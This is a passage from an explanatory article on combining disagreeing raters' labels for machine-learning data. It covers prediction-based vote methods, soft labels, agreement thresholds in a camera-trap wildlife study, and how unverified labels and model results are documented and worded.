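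The method beat the majority in all three groups that had shown knowledge, but never by much. Among the football experts, the difference was 2.5 games out of 216, with ties counting as half. It did worst among people who only believed they were experts. A team should therefore test its raters' knowledge before using the method, rather than ask them to rate themselves.

The method can fail when a minority is wrong but knows that it is a minority. No way of counting the votes could show who was right about the wrists with hairline fractures that only raters A and B noticed. Suppose A and B expect 20% of raters to say "broken", and C, D and E expect 5%. The average prediction is 11% and the actual share is 40%, so the method correctly chooses "broken". But if A and B had mistaken a harmless line for a crack that most people overlook, they would make the same predictions, and the method would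 choose their false alarm.

Language models seem to benefit less than people. In *Beyond Majority Voting: LLM Aggregation by Leveraging Higher-Order Information*, Rui Ai, Yuqi Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced the predictions with estimates based on how often the models' answers coincide. They prove that the right answer's average lead is then no larger than in an ordinary vote. They attribute this to models having less of the systematic bias that the method exploits, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the large shared errors that Kohli and others have measured. The paper's main proof also assumes that models make independent errors, although the result is extended to a more general setting.

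### Keeping the spread of votes

When no method can settle which answer is right, a team can at least keep the disagreement in the data. In training, this means replacing the single label with the share of raters who gave each answer. For a yes/no question, the usual training penalty is

−(q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p))

where q is the label and p is the model's estimated probability of "yes". If 70% of raters say "yes" and q is 0.7, the penalty is lowest when p is also 0.7. If the team uses the majority label, q is 1, and training pushes p towards certainty.

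The spread of raters' votes can help with factual labels as well as labels that record people's responses, because it can show which examples raters found hard. But a 70% vote doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right. Only 40% of the raters said "broken" for the two wrists with hairline fractures, though both were certainly broken. If all the raters make the same mistake, their votes will show no disagreement.

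A small panel also gives a poor estimate of the spread. If three of five raters say "yes", the share among all possible raters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If 30 of 50 say "yes", the range is about 45% to 74%. CIFAR-10H has about 50 human votes for each photograph in the CIFAR-10 test set. Teams that can't afford that many votes for all their data could collect them for the test set only.

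Keeping the votes makes scoring fairer too. VQA v2 is a benchmark of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people, and the most common answer becomes the official one. Guo found that fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer on 19% of the questions in a large sample, and on 66% of the questions that all six tested models got wrong. Many of these apparent failures may just be less popular answers. The benchmark's own scoring rule is more forgiving, because it gives full credit to any answer that at least three of the ten people gave.

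### How much agreement to require

Another common approach is to keep one label per example, but only if enough raters agree on it. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, tested how much agreement to require. They used photographs of Kenyan wildlife from automatic cameras, each classified by 12 online volunteers. They built three training sets with agreement thresholds of 100%, 90% and 66%, or 12, 11 and 8 votes. Each set had 700 images of each of 17 species. They trained models on these sets and tested them on about 10,000 images that an expert had classified.

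The 66% threshold gave the most accurate model overall, and its advantage was greatest on images that had divided the volunteers. Hockerts and colleagues measured that division by entropy,

−sum of (share of votes for a species × log₂ of that share)

which is 0 if all 12 volunteers agree and 0.92 if they split 8 to 4. A strict threshold removes most of the images in which an animal is far away, half hidden or badly lit. For these models, a few wrong labels apparently did less harm than never seeing such images.

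Part of the lower threshold's advantage may come from repeated images in the unanimous set. Only 351 photographs of helmeted guineafowl had unanimous labels, so the researchers used nearly all of them twice to reach 700, and this species gained the most from the lower threshold. But only 5 of the 17 species needed repeated images, and the 66% threshold also did best on a second collection, from the Serengeti, though by a smaller margin. Lowering the threshold didn't help when the researchers trained a model on the Serengeti images and then adapted it to the Kenyan ones.

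The volunteers' shared errors could still reach the model. When the researchers used all the available images instead of 700 per species, common animals dominated the training set. Like the volunteers, the model then tended to mistake the rarer Grévy's zebra for the plains zebra but not the reverse. If a project used that model to check its volunteers, the model and the volunteers would often give the same wrong label.

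The study supports including moderately disputed images in training. It doesn't show whether a threshold below 66% would work better still, or whether training on the full spread of votes would work better than either. In a test set, a strict threshold also makes every model look better than it will be in use, because it leaves out the disputed images.

### Documenting labels that nobody has checked

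If a dataset's labels rest on agreement alone, the people who use it need to know. The team should record:

- What the label is meant to capture and what the raters could see. "Infected, judged by doctors from a recording of a cough" tells a user much more than "infected".
- Who the raters were, how many judged each example, and the exact rule for combining their answers.
- What happened to the examples that raters couldn't decide. Guo's volunteer called 10% of the ImageNet-A labels wrong, but marked 60 of the 200 images "unclear". Counting all of those as correct or all as wrong gives a range of 7% to 37%.
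- How well the raters agreed with each other, and with themselves when they saw an example again, with a warning that neither figure shows how often they were right.
- How they did on planted examples, how many there were, and where those answers came from. If the answers came from experts who agreed with each other, the team shouldn't call them known truth.
- Which mistakes the raters might share, and what measurement or outcome could reveal them later.

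A team that labels data by majority vote should publish the individual votes where privacy allows, so that other people can combine them using a different rule or correct the labels if a trustworthy measurement becomes available.

The wording of a model's results also matters. The FDA's 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, which isn't specific to AI, advises against the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" when the comparison isn't with a reference standard. It recommends "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead. These are calculated the same way but describe only how often the test agrees with the comparison method. If doctors label 100 coughs "infected" and a model gives 90 of them the same label, its positive percent agreement is 90%, but the company selling it can't say that it detects 90% of infections.
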